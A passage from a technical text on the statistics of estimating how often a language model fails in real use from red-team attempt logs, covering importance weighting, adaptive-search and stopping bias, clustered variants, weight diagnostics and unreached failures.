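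The distribution of ordinary prompts varies with date, type of user and region. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided the English prompts in WildChat by these three attributes and compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that runs from 0 for very different collections to 1 for matching ones. Random samples scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different regions about 0.05.

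The regional score is close to the bottom of the scale, although both groups are ordinary people using the same chatbot. A score near zero between red-team prompts and user prompts would therefore not show that weighting is hopeless. The same study measured how well a language model trained on one group's prompts predicted another's, which is closer to a measurement in nats. By that measure, the shifts between groups were not much larger than those between random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the model's earlier training on large amounts of text made the other group's prompts easy to predict.

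Nobody can convert similarity scores of this kind into a required number of attempts. If every red-team prompt ended with a stray space and no user prompt did, the KL divergence would be infinite, but an embedding might barely change. A fixed range is a further problem, because Sanz-Alonso shows that total variation and Hellinger distance, which both have a maximum value, give almost no information about sample size. With tolerances of 0.1, the bound from total variation requires only seven attempts even when the two distributions don't overlap. MAUVE also has a fixed range, so it could give nearly the same score to gaps of 10 and 100 nats.

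### Coarser features and a decisive measurement

Describing prompts by a few features makes the gap smaller. If cell k has share p_k of the target and q_k of the search, the total divergence splits exactly into two parts:

L = Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k) + Σ p_k L_k,

where L_k is the divergence between users' prompts and the search's prompts within cell k. Weights based on features have to bridge only the first part. In the four-kinds example that part is 2.5 nats, which is well within the reach of 1,000 attempts and of an ordinary classifier. If the exact strings are 30 nats apart, the other 27.5 nats are differences within kinds, and the weights ignore them.

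When those differences affect failure, ignoring them causes the selection bias within feature cells that limits classifier weights. Finer features reduce that bias but increase the difference between red-team and ordinary prompts that the weights must correct for. Engineers who train language models face a similar choice. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, weights for whole responses degenerate, so engineers weight single tokens, turns or opening passages instead.

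The dispute therefore turns on how large the failure gap is in practice, and a developer could measure it. The search should use an attacker model with recorded probabilities, so that q(x) is exact. The developer would run the target model on 100,000 random prompts from real use, which at the example's failure rate would produce about 72 failures. For each failing prompt, it would compute

log p̂(x) − log q(x) + log(1/μ),

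with p̂ from a language model fitted to users' prompts and μ from the same random sample. The average over the failing prompts estimates L_F.

Estimating this distance requires much less accuracy than estimating the weights. An error of 3 nats per prompt would ruin the weights, but a gap of 6 nats would still be distinguishable from one of 30. If the log ratios had a standard deviation of 5 nats across prompts, their average over 72 failures would have a standard error of about 0.6 nats.

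If the result were below about 7 nats, 1,000 attempts could be enough for exact-string weights, provided the team could also compute those weights accurately. At 10 nats, the team would need a log about the size of Ganguli and colleagues'. Above 20 nats, exact-string weighting would need hundreds of millions of attempts, so the team could weight only by coarser features. The same 72 failures would help check those features for selection bias.

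## Whether a search that reacts to its results can be treated as a sample

The sample sizes calculated from the failure gap assume that every attempt is an independent draw from one proposal distribution q. Red teams rarely search that way. They usually choose new attempts based on earlier results, so the search has no single q. A red-teamer tries variations on a failure and gives up on topics where the model answers well. Automated searches can also adapt, as when Perez and colleagues fed an attacker model's more successful questions back into its prompt.

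### Weighting each attempt by its own probability

Importance weighting can do without independence and without a constant q. Write hₜ for everything the search has seen before attempt t, and qₜ(x | hₜ) for the probability that attempt t produces prompt x given that history. The weight of the attempt is then wₜ = p(xₜ)/qₜ(xₜ | hₜ), and the expected value of its contribution, given the history, is

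Σ qₜ(x | hₜ) · [p(x)/qₜ(x | hₜ)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = μ.

This holds for every history, so the average over n attempts also has expected value μ. Each attempt's error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, so the errors are uncorrelated and their variances add as they would for independent attempts.

For example, suppose a search over the four kinds of prompt spends 40% of its attempts on kind C until a kind-C prompt fails, and 80% after that. At that point the weight of a kind-C prompt falls from 0.02475 to 0.012375. An attempt contributes 0.40 × 0.02475 × 0.05 = 0.000495 on average through kind C before the change, and 0.80 × 0.012375 × 0.05 = 0.000495 after it.

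The team has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because stopping in response to results reintroduces bias. Overlap must also hold at every step. If the search completely drops a kind of prompt after disappointing results, later attempts cannot produce failures of that kind, and their expected contribution falls below μ.

Some reactive searches could meet these conditions. In the method from Perez and colleagues, the attacker model writes each question after reading a prompt that the team can log. The model's token probabilities given that prompt give qₜ, as long as it samples from its whole vocabulary. Wu and Hilton's independent-token search already worked this way from batch to batch. For human red-teamers, qₜ can't be computed at any step.

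Even with exact probabilities, a search that narrows its focus makes the estimate noisier. If raising kind C to 80% cuts kind A from 5% to 1%, the weight of a kind-A prompt rises from 18 to 90. The problem is worse when the weights are computed for exact strings. An attacker model that has converged on variants of one prompt gives those variants high probability, so each gets a tiny weight, and the estimate is correct on average only because of rare draws with enormous weights. A team that wants a failure rate as well as a list of failures should therefore reserve some of its attempts for the original broad search.

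### What a model fitted to the whole log estimates

Most teams have no step-by-step probabilities. They would pool all their prompts and fit a classifier or a language model to the pool, which estimates the average distribution of that one run,

q̄(x) = (1/n) Σ qₜ(x | hₜ).

If the search changes on a schedule that doesn't depend on its results, q̄ is the same in every run, and weighting by it is unbiased. In a reactive search, q̄ depends on what the run finds. For example, one run may find a kind-C failure early and spend most of its attempts there, while another run with the same rules and target model finds none and moves on.

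The weights could instead use q*(x), the probability that a randomly chosen attempt in a randomly chosen run of the search uses prompt x. Weights of p(x)/q*(x) make the estimate unbiased, however strongly the attempts depend on one another, because its expected value depends only on each attempt's distribution across runs. But q* averages over every run the search could have produced, and the log of one run doesn't show what would have happened in the others.

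The effect of using q̄ instead is easiest to see with kinds. If a run makes n_k attempts of kind k, the pooled weight of each is p_k ÷ (n_k/n), and the estimate becomes

Σ p_k · (failures of kind k / n_k).

The estimate multiplies each kind's share of real use by its failure rate in the log. It is right on average only if those failure rates are right on average, and they usually aren't when the search reacts to its results.

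Suppose the search tries each kind 20 times, abandons it if nothing fails, and otherwise makes 980 more attempts. Kind C, whose failure rate is 0.05, produces no failure in its first 20 attempts in 36% of runs. Those runs record a rate of zero and the others record about 0.05, so the average recorded rate is 0.032. For kind B, whose true rate is 0.001, the average recorded rate is 0.00004. The estimated failure rate over all kinds averages 0.00038, about half the true 0.000725. But a typical run gives about 0.00055 if it kept kind C and about 0.00005 if it did not.

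A longer run does not help if the search never returns to a kind it has dropped. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, give an extreme case in which the first result determines which of two sources an experimenter samples from then on. The expected number of draws from the first source grows without limit as the run gets longer. Yet in a fixed share of runs, the observed average for that source never approaches its true average, because the experimenter drew from it only once and the draw was unlucky.

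### Sampling, stopping and choosing

Statisticians study such searches as multi-armed bandit problems, in which an experimenter repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a random reward. For a red team, each kind of prompt is an arm and a failure is the reward.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that if an experimenter favours arms that have done well so far, then under mild conditions the observed average of every arm is biased downward. This happens because an arm that starts with lucky results gets more draws, which pull its average back towards the true value, while an arm that starts with unlucky results gets few further draws to correct its low average.

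In their smallest example, the experimenter draws once from each of two arms and then draws again from whichever did better, with ties going to the first. If the true rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the average for the first arm is too low by

½ μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂.

With kind C as the first arm and kind D as the second, the observed rates average 0.038 instead of 0.05 and 0.38 instead of 0.50. Both are 24% too low after only one choice.

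The result of Nie and colleagues applies to an arm picked in advance and a fixed number of draws. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, extended it to experiments that also decide from the results when to stop and which arm to report. For an arm picked in advance, the bias of its observed rate r̂ after N draws is

−Cov(r̂, N) / E[N].

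The observed rate is too low on average when good results lead to more draws (positive covariance) and too high when they end the experiment early (negative covariance).

Stopping can have a very large effect. Suppose a red team tests until the first failure, at attempt n, and reports a rate of 1/n. If the true rate is μ, the average report is

μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ),

which for μ = 0.01 comes to 0.047, nearly five times too high. About one run in ten produces a failure within the first ten attempts. Those runs report rates of at least 0.1, and they account for three-fifths of the average.

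A team can avoid the bias from stopping at a failure by continuing until the k-th failure, with k at least 2, and reporting (k − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the total number of attempts. The formula leaves out the last attempt because the stopping rule guarantees that it is a failure. The resulting fraction is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

| Stop at failure number | Average of k/n | Average of (k − 1)/(n − 1) |
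|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | not usable |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

With k = 2, the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 0.019, almost twice the rate it estimates, so a team should wait for more failures if it can. The correction also works with importance weights when q stays constant. The team adds up the weights of all the failures except the last and divides by n − 1. The correction is not guaranteed to work in a reactive search, where fixing n beforehand is safer.

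Choosing what to report also biases rates upward. Suppose ten categories of harm all have a failure rate of 5%, and the team tests each with 100 prompts. On average, the highest of the ten observed rates will be 8.6%. In their other paper, Shin and colleagues add a fourth source of bias, rewinding, which means analysing the data after the experiment as they stood at some earlier moment, such as when the observed rate peaked.

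Red teams sample adaptively when they follow up on what worked, stop adaptively when they quit after finding a convincing example, and choose adaptively when they lead a summary with the worst category. Together, these can bias a measured failure rate up or down. Shin and colleagues proved that for one well-known bandit algorithm that does all three, the winner's observed average is biased upward. So although adaptive sampling alone biases rates downward, a red team can't assume that its rates are underestimates.

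### One discovery and 300 variants

The bandit results assume that returning to an arm means taking a fresh draw from it. But a red-teamer who has just found a failure of kind C changes a few words in the prompt that caused it, rather than writing another typical prompt of that kind, and the new version will probably cause a failure too.

Suppose 100 of the 400 kind-C attempts are fresh prompts, of which five fail, and the other 300 are variants of one of those five. If 270 of the variants fail, the observed failure rate for kind C is 275/400, or 0.69, instead of 0.05. Weighting by kind then gives an overall failure rate of 0.0070, almost ten times the true rate. The bias is now upward because the team wrote most of the kind-C prompts to resemble a known failure.

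A language model fitted to the log could correct for this in principle. It would give high probability to wordings close to the 300 variants, so each variant would get a small weight. A topic-based classifier would treat all 400 prompts alike.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information from such clusters with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of members in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two members. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. Kaur applies this to benchmarks whose prompts come from shared templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With 25 prompts per template it is 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 prompts is worth about 150.

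The correlation between close variants is much higher. For one discovery and its 300 variants, a correlation of 0.9 gives a design effect of 271, so the 301 attempts count as only 1.1 independent attempts.

Kaur's formula uses the average cluster size, which suits templates of similar length but not a red team's log. The 400 kind-C attempts form 100 families averaging four members, which gives a design effect of 3.7 and an apparent 108 independent attempts. When cluster sizes differ widely, m should be the family size averaged over attempts, Σmᵢ²/n, which is 227 here. The design effect is then about 204, so the raw failure rate of the 400 attempts is as noisy as a rate from two independent attempts.

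Deleting the 300 variants leaves 100 fresh prompts, which count as 100 attempts and have a failure rate of 5%. The team should keep the prompt that started each family, because it wrote that prompt before it knew the outcome. Keeping the most successful member would again select prompts by their results. Adjusting for the design effect alone would widen the error bar around 0.69 but would not remove the bias, which arises because families grow large when their first member fails.

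### The same problem in software testing

Fuzzing is automated software testing that feeds a program very large numbers of generated inputs. Testers want to know how likely it is that, if they stopped now, the next input would have revealed something new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this problem to that of ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they have missed. Each program behaviour, such as taking a particular branch in the code, counts as a species.

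Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimator. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n draws, the probability that the next draw belongs to an unseen species is about

f₁ / n.

A draw adds a new type to the rest of the sample only if that type appears nowhere else in it, so the share of such draws estimates the chance that a further draw would be a new type. If a red team sorts the failures from 1,000 independent attempts into types and finds that six types occurred exactly once, it would estimate a 0.6% chance that the next attempt finds a new type. This estimate applies to the search, and a user's chance of meeting an unseen type could be very different.

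This estimate is still valid when the search favors some inputs, as long as that preference stays the same. Böhme's example is a tool that tests compilers mainly with programs that contain loops, because those have exposed more bugs in the past. But many modern fuzzers save every input that reaches new code as a seed and produce later inputs by altering the seeds, much as a red-teamer alters a prompt that worked. Each new seed changes the chance of further discoveries.

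Opinions about how much this matters have changed. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of running a popular fuzzer of this type, and found reasonably low bias. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for searches without feedback substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

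If a red team follows every discovery with variants, it soon has several examples of every type of failure it knows. No type then appears exactly once, so f₁ is zero and the estimated chance of finding a new type is also zero, however many remain. Counting only the prompt that started each family of variants avoids this particular error.

Clusters can also make the estimate too high. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth test enters a rarely visited part of a program and executes about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that execute at least one piece seen only once. There are three such tests, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, with feedback turned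 off, this change reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value.

Corrections for feedback were also tested on the same programs. One, called Reset, counts only behaviours seen once since the fuzzer last added a seed. Its estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another, called Mean Local, keeps a separate Good-Turing estimate for each seed and averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each seed. It was too high by a factor of about 70, or about 30 when it counted tests instead of pieces of code. These errors arose in 24-hour campaigns, where testers could check the estimates by running the fuzzer for longer. A red team with 1,000 attempts has no reason to expect the same formulas to be more accurate.

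Ecologists have an exact correction for one kind of reactive search. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points to adaptive cluster sampling, in which a biologist who finds a rare species also searches the neighbouring plots. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each observation by the probability that the survey would include it. This is importance weighting with known probabilities, so it requires a search that follows fixed rules. Böhme also suggests measuring the bias during a campaign by comparing predictions with later results. A red team could predict how many new types of failure it will find in its next 200 attempts, then compare that number with what it finds.

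Another check is to run the search without feedback. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare fuzzers with feedback on and off. The comparison would test a proposal that the bias has largely disappeared when the number of behaviours seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. A red team can easily make a similar comparison by running its attacker model again with the same instructions but without showing it any results. The difference between the two logs shows how much the search reacts to its results.

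### The campaign as the unit of trial

Kaur concludes that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial rather than 100, because the attempts depend on each other. An independent replication must start again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks counting adaptive prompts as separate trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such statistics in their own favour.

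One campaign can still be strong evidence about whether a model is safe. Kaur considers a procedure that finds a failure in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% of campaigns against a safe one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.0005 rather than 0.001. But whether a campaign finds a failure doesn't measure how often the model fails in use.

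Kaur's rule is too strict for estimating failure rates in some cases. If the probabilities were recorded at each step, each attempt's error is uncorrelated with the rest, so a single campaign of 1,000 attempts can supply 1,000 useful terms. A log that marks which prompts were fresh starts also contains more than one observation. Without either kind of record, the campaign is the right unit, and a team with only one campaign cannot calculate a standard error.

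Running several independent campaigns would solve much of the problem. The spread of their estimates gives a valid standard error regardless of what happened within each campaign. A team could also fit a classifier or language model to the prompts from all but one campaign and use it to weight the prompts from the remaining one. With enough campaigns, the fitted distribution approaches q*, the average over all possible runs, and the bias from using one run's own average disappears.

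Replication also allows a simple correction for adaptive sampling and stopping. Shin and colleagues show that an arm's expected number of payoffs equals its true rate times its expected number of draws, even when the experimenter samples and stops in response to results. A team should therefore divide total failures by total attempts across campaigns instead of averaging the campaigns' rates. In the example where the search abandons a kind after 20 attempts without a failure, averaging the kind-C rates of 20 campaigns gives about 0.032, with a standard error of 0.006. Dividing the totals gives 0.05, to within about 4%. Similarly, 100 campaigns that each stop at the first failure would make about 10,000 attempts in total, and 100/10,000 is the true rate of 0.01. The correction requires fresh draws within each kind, so the variants must be removed first.

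A large human red team may already contain replicated campaigns, if its members worked separately and did not exchange tips. The log of Ganguli and colleagues would then contain 324 campaigns, one per worker. About 50 workers wrote 80% of the attacks, so a typical attack comes from a worker who wrote about 500. Even if the correlation between outcomes of the same worker's attacks were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 26, and the 38,961 attacks would provide as much information as roughly 1,500 independent ones.

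## What diagnostics on the weights can and cannot detect

Unequal weights reduce the information in a log, as does similarity between attempts. Statisticians measure the loss with two numbers computed from the weights, the effective sample size and Pareto k-hat. Supporters of importance weighting rely on these numbers to detect bad estimates, which often works when the weights are exact. But a red team usually has to estimate its weights, and then both numbers can look excellent even when the estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of 300.

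### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of n weighted attempts is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single attempt has all the weight. In the example with four kinds of prompt, a run with the expected number of attempts of each kind has weights that add up to 1,000 and squared weights that add up to 16,254. Its effective sample size is 1,000²/16,254, or about 61. Nearly all of the squared total comes from the 50 attempts of kind A, which each have a weight of 18.

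The formula gives 0.545²/0.01226, or about 24, for the 220 expected failures alone. None of these failures is of kind A, and the 20 of kind C account for 91% of the weight.

The 61 applies to questions about all of users' prompts, such as their average length, and to the noise in the denominator of the self-normalised estimator. The 24 is more relevant to the failure rate, which depends mainly on the weights of the failures. It gives a relative standard error of 1/√24, or about 20%, the same as for a count of 24 failures in a random sample.

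A team that reported this error would be far too confident. Its estimate would typically be 0.000545 ± 0.00011, but the standard deviation across runs is 0.0013, about 12 times as large. Most of that variation comes from the few runs that contain a kind A or kind B failure. A single kind B failure lowers the failures' effective sample size from 24 to 3.5, and a single kind A failure lowers it to about 1. So the diagnostic looks best in the six runs out of seven that missed these failures.

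The formula is also only a rough approximation of the effective sample size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) starts by defining this as the number of random draws from the target that would give an equally precise estimate. For the failure rate in the example, that number is about 430, but the formula gives 61. To derive the formula from the definition, statisticians ignore the estimator's bias, assume independent draws from a single proposal, and drop the outcome from the calculation. The result can never exceed n. If the red team replaces half its attempts with random user prompts, its 1,000 attempts give an estimate as precise as about 2,800 random draws would, but the formula gives 564.

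According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a low effective sample size is a symptom of malfunction, but a high one does not imply that the method works well. Mousavi and Elvira (2026) give an example with exact weights in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*. Their target had five separate peaks, and they drew 500 samples from each of five proposals. With one proposal on each peak, the effective sample size was 79% of the sample. With all five on the same peak, it was still 73%, although the other four peaks had almost no samples.

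Mousavi and Elvira also suggest computing an effective number of proposals, which discounts proposals whose weighted samples lie close together. This number was 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. A red team could treat each worker as a proposal and check whether 50 workers amount to 50 different searches or only three. But the measure only compares the workers with one another, so it would not reveal a kind of prompt that they all neglected.

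### Pareto smoothing and k-hat

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, examine the largest weights, because these do the most damage. For S attempts, their procedure has three steps:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, rounded down. For 1,000 attempts, M is 94.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to these weights. It has a threshold u, a scale σ and a shape k. A larger k means a heavier tail, and the fitted value is k-hat.
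3. Replace the z-th smallest of the M weights with approximately the value that the fitted distribution predicts for that rank, u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − ½)/M)⁻ᵏ − 1]. If this exceeds the largest raw weight, use the largest raw weight instead.

With u = σ = 1, k = 0.7 and M = 94, the three largest smoothed weights are 55, 25 and 18. If the largest raw weight were 400, smoothing would lower it to 55. Smoothing usually causes less bias than a cap because it spreads the largest weights out according to the shape of the tail instead of giving them all the same value.

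The thresholds for k-hat come from the mathematics of heavy tails. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual error formulas apply in large samples. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the raw weights have infinite variance, but the smoothed estimate and its standard error are still useful in practice. At 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many attempts, versus four in ordinary sampling. Above 0.7, bias dominates the error and more attempts help very little.

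Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, used 0.7 as a fixed limit for any sample size. The 2024 version adds a rule of thumb for the number of attempts required,

S = 10^(1/(1 − k)),

which gives 100 attempts for a k of 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7 and 100,000 for 0.8. Solving for k gives a limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend using this or 0.7, whichever is lower. The limit is 0.5 for 100 attempts and 0.67 for 1,000, and it reaches 0.7 at about 2,000.

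Their simulations support k-hat as a warning sign when the weights are exact. In one, they drew 10,000 samples from a proposal with heavier tails than the target, which guarantees that the weights are bounded and have finite variance. Classical theory therefore predicts accurate estimates given enough samples. But the estimates became unreliable as the number of dimensions increased from 1 to 1,024. At 128 dimensions, only a few samples had any noticeable weight, and k-hat indicated the problem. This matters for prompts because a long text also has many dimensions.

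Other researchers have found the diagnostics useful too. In *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data*, Box (2022) combined results from computers that each held part of a dataset, and reported that effective sample size and k-hat together identified when the estimators did badly. In *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, Vehtari and Bockting (2026) tested methods for estimating how well a statistical model predicts data left out of its fitting. They ran the methods 100 times on each of up to 37 combinations of models and datasets and compared the results with a more accurate reference. They concluded that Pareto-smoothed estimates can be trusted only if k-hat is below 0.7 for every left-out part of the data.

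In the same paper, Vehtari and Bockting cite an evaluation of moment matching, which transforms the samples to fit the target better and uses k-hat to decide when to stop (*Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, 2019). Moment matching lowered k-hat but did not always improve the estimate. For smoothed importance sampling, they now use it only as a check.

### The tail that matters for failures

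An ordinary k-hat is unsuitable for a red team because it is fitted to the largest weights, whether or not the model fails on those prompts. The weights in the example take only four distinct values, too few for a sensible Pareto fit, but a fit would use the 94 largest weights. These belong to 50 prompts of kind A and 44 of kind B, and in a typical run the model fails on none of them.

Vehtari and colleagues also define a separate k-hat for the weight times the outcome, which for a red team is w(x)f(x). This product is zero for every attempt that did not break the model, and the zeros can spoil the fit. For outcomes that can be zero, the 2017 version replaces the product with √(1 + f²) · w. Because a red team's f is either 0 or 1, this only raises a failure's weight by 41% relative to that of a pass, and the result barely differs from the ordinary k-hat. A red team could instead fit the tail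 to the failures' weights alone, but treating 220 failures as the whole sample would lower the limit for k-hat to 0.57.

Even this version depends on the failures the search happened to find. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct a case in which a heavy tail looks thin in most small samples, but they have not seen this in their own simulations and applications, except with very few samples. Red-teaming can easily produce such a case. In the example, w(x)f(x) can be as high as 18, but in six runs out of seven the largest value observed is 0.02475.

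### When the weights are estimates

So far the weights have been exact. If a classifier or a fitted language model estimates them instead, effective sample size and k-hat describe the spread of the estimates, whether or not the estimates are correct.

Suppose a classifier learned nothing and gives every prompt a weight of 1. The effective sample size is then 1,000, the maximum possible, and the weights have no heavy tail for k-hat to detect. The estimated failure rate is 22%, with a reported standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the true rate is 0.07%.

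The table shows the diagnostics for this classifier and for the modified weights discussed earlier, calculated using the plain estimator and the expected number of attempts of each kind.

| Weights | Effective sample size, all attempts | Effective sample size, failures | Average weight | Average estimate relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 61 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Capped at 1 | 216 | 24 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
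| Flattened (square root) | 158 | 73 | 0.40 | 8.9 |
| Floor at 0.1 | 70 | 220 | 1.07 | 31 |
| All equal to 1 | 1,000 | 220 | 1 | 304 |

Every change to the exact weights raises the overall effective sample size and makes the estimate worse. A team that chose the classifier with the highest effective sample size would tend to choose the one that had learned least.

The cap does little harm here only because kind A rarely fails. The diagnostics cannot detect this, because the overall effective sample size would be 216 however often kind A failed. A cap also removes the heavy tail that k-hat is meant to detect. In simulations by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, capping biased the estimate when the tail was heavy, and the reported standard error was too small.

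A team can avoid part of this problem by computing both diagnostics before capping the weights. But when there is a density chasm, the classifier may never produce extreme weights, so there would be none to detect even before capping.

Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022), in *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference*, faced a similar difficulty with models based on differential equations, whose weights they could compute only approximately. They used k-hat, but also increased the numerical solver's accuracy until its solutions stopped changing. A red team could likewise retrain its classifier with more data and check whether the weights stop changing. This would be weaker evidence, because a classifier that lacks an important feature can settle on the wrong weights, while their solver was certain to approach the right answer as its accuracy increased.

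### Comparing the weights with known answers

To test whether estimated weights are correct, the team needs a fact it knows independently. The easiest to use is that true weights average 1 over the search's prompts. In the example, the average of the true weights over 1,000 attempts usually falls between 0.88 and 1.12. The capped and flattened weights fail this check because their averages are well outside that range.

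Chatterjee and Diaconis show why the average weight is worth checking even if the weights are exact. In their example, samples from a fair coin are weighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. With 100 samples, the average weight is typically around 0.1 instead of 1. Its estimated standard deviation stays fairly small throughout, so a team relying on that estimate would accept the result far too early.

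As an alternative, they propose checking that the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, stays below about 1%. But they also give a counterexample in which a search picks uniformly from a million prompts, one of which makes up half of real use. Every other prompt has a weight of ½. Until the search finds the common prompt, all the weights are equal, and the only sign of trouble is that they average ½ instead of 1. A team that knows its weights only up to a constant factor can't check that average.

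The average is a poor test of the weights that matter most to a red team, because kinds C and D together contribute only 0.01 to it. The miscalibrated classifier described earlier, which more than tripled the weight of kind C, gives an average of 1.02, well within the noise. The classifier that learned nothing also passes, with an average of exactly 1.

A better test for those errors is to compare the weighted prompts with the reference sample on features that weren't used to fit the weights, since calibration weights match the features they were fitted to by construction. If a team labels prompts by kind, for example, the classifier that learned nothing gives kind D a share of 40%, compared with 0.01% in real use. The miscalibrated classifier gives kind C a share of 3.2% instead of 1%, and a reference sample of 10,000 prompts, 99 of them of kind C, is large enough to reveal the error. The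 test is less precise for features of everyday prompts. If half of users' prompts have a feature, an effective sample size of 61 leaves its estimated share uncertain by about six percentage points.

A match on features cannot reveal the bias that comes from choosing prompts because they fail. Overall agreement can also hide errors in a subgroup. Tigre and Souto cite a panel of simulated voters whose answers correlated with real voters' answers at 0.90 or higher overall, but at only about 0.02 among political independents. They use their diagnostics to reject a panel, never to certify one. Certification requires real answers that the panel did not use. For a red team, those are measured failures on users' prompts.

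The classifier's calibration on held-out prompts is hard to check at the smallest probabilities. Of the roughly 400 pooled prompts of kind D, about one comes from the reference sample. Finding exactly one is consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so the weight of kind D could be several times too low or far too high. A reference sample of 100,000 would contain about ten such prompts, enough to check the weight to within about 30%. Even perfect calibration would not show that the classifier uses the right features.

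The most demanding check is to run the whole procedure on a failure that is common enough to count directly. Suppose an older model fails on 60% of kind C and 90% of kind D, and is as reliable as the current model on the rest. Its failure rate is 0.0062, so 10,000 reference prompts would produce about 62 failures, enough to measure the rate to within 13%. With exact weights, 1,000 red-team attempts would estimate the same rate to within about 21%. With weights from the miscalibrated classifier, the estimate would be 0.020, and the team would notice that it was more than three times the directly counted rate.

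A common failure on everyday prompts would be a much worse test. Suppose the team instead keeps the current model and adopts a looser definition of failure, under which the model fails on 1%, 2%, 20% and 80% of prompts of kinds A, B, C and D. The failure rate is then 1.3%, and kind A accounts for 70% of it. The miscalibrated classifier would make the estimate only 36% too high, and nobody would notice because the estimate's standard deviation is about as large as the rate. The test failure should therefore occur on the same sort of prompts as the rare failure the team wants to estimate.

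Weights that pass even a well-chosen test can still give a wrong estimate for the current model. In the health surveys of Wang and colleagues, the same weights worked for cancer deaths but not for deaths from heart disease. Red-teamers also choose prompts because they break the current model. Those prompts may be less unusual for an older model, so a test on the older model could miss the selection bias. To test for that bias as well, the team could have red-teamers attack the older model from scratch, under the same instructions and rewards.

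## Failures the search never reached

Correct weights restore the proportions of the prompts in a red team's log, but they cannot add prompts that the search was unable to produce. The estimate therefore leaves out any failures that users encounter on those prompts.

### A lower bound on the failure rate

Let R be the set of prompts that the search can produce, meaning those with q(x) above zero. With exact weights, the expected value of the plain estimator is

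Importance weighting can't correct for failures the search never reaches. Suppose deployment produces input x with probability p(x), the search produces it with probability q(x), and the model fails on it with probability f(x). If R is the set of inputs the search can produce and μ is the failure rate in deployment, the expected value of the weighted estimate is
Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) over x in R = Σ p(x) f(x) over x in R
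= μ − Σ p(x) f(x) over x outside R ≤ μ.
On average, the estimate is therefore too low by the probability that deployment produces a failure outside R.

On average, the estimate is too low by exactly the contribution of the failures the search cannot reach. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove the same result in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* for systems such as recommenders, whose logs contain no evidence about items the system never showed. They point out that the error is bias, so clipping the weights does not help, and the error persists even with unlimited data.

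Suppose the red team in the four-kinds example spends half its attempts on kind C, half on kind D and none on A or B. Its estimate converges to 0.000495 + 0.00005 = 0.000545, below the true rate of 0.000725. The estimate also looks precise. Its standard deviation over 1,000 attempts is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0013 for the original search, because this search never samples the rare failures that made the original estimate noisy. With 10,000 attempts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.00048 to 0.00061 and exclude the true rate.

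The lower bound holds for the average over runs, so a single run can exceed the true rate by chance. The bound also applies only to the plain estimator. The self-normalised estimator would converge to 0.0545, which is the correct failure rate among prompts of kinds C and D but 75 times too high as an overall rate. A team could report 0.0545 if it made clear that the figure covers only 1% of use.

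The gap also gives an upper bound, because at worst the model fails on every missing prompt. Sachdeva and colleagues call the share of the target that falls on those prompts the support divergence. Here it is 0.99, so the bound is useless. If the search had missed only kind D, the estimate would converge to 0.000675 and the bound would be 0.000775, only 7% above the true value.

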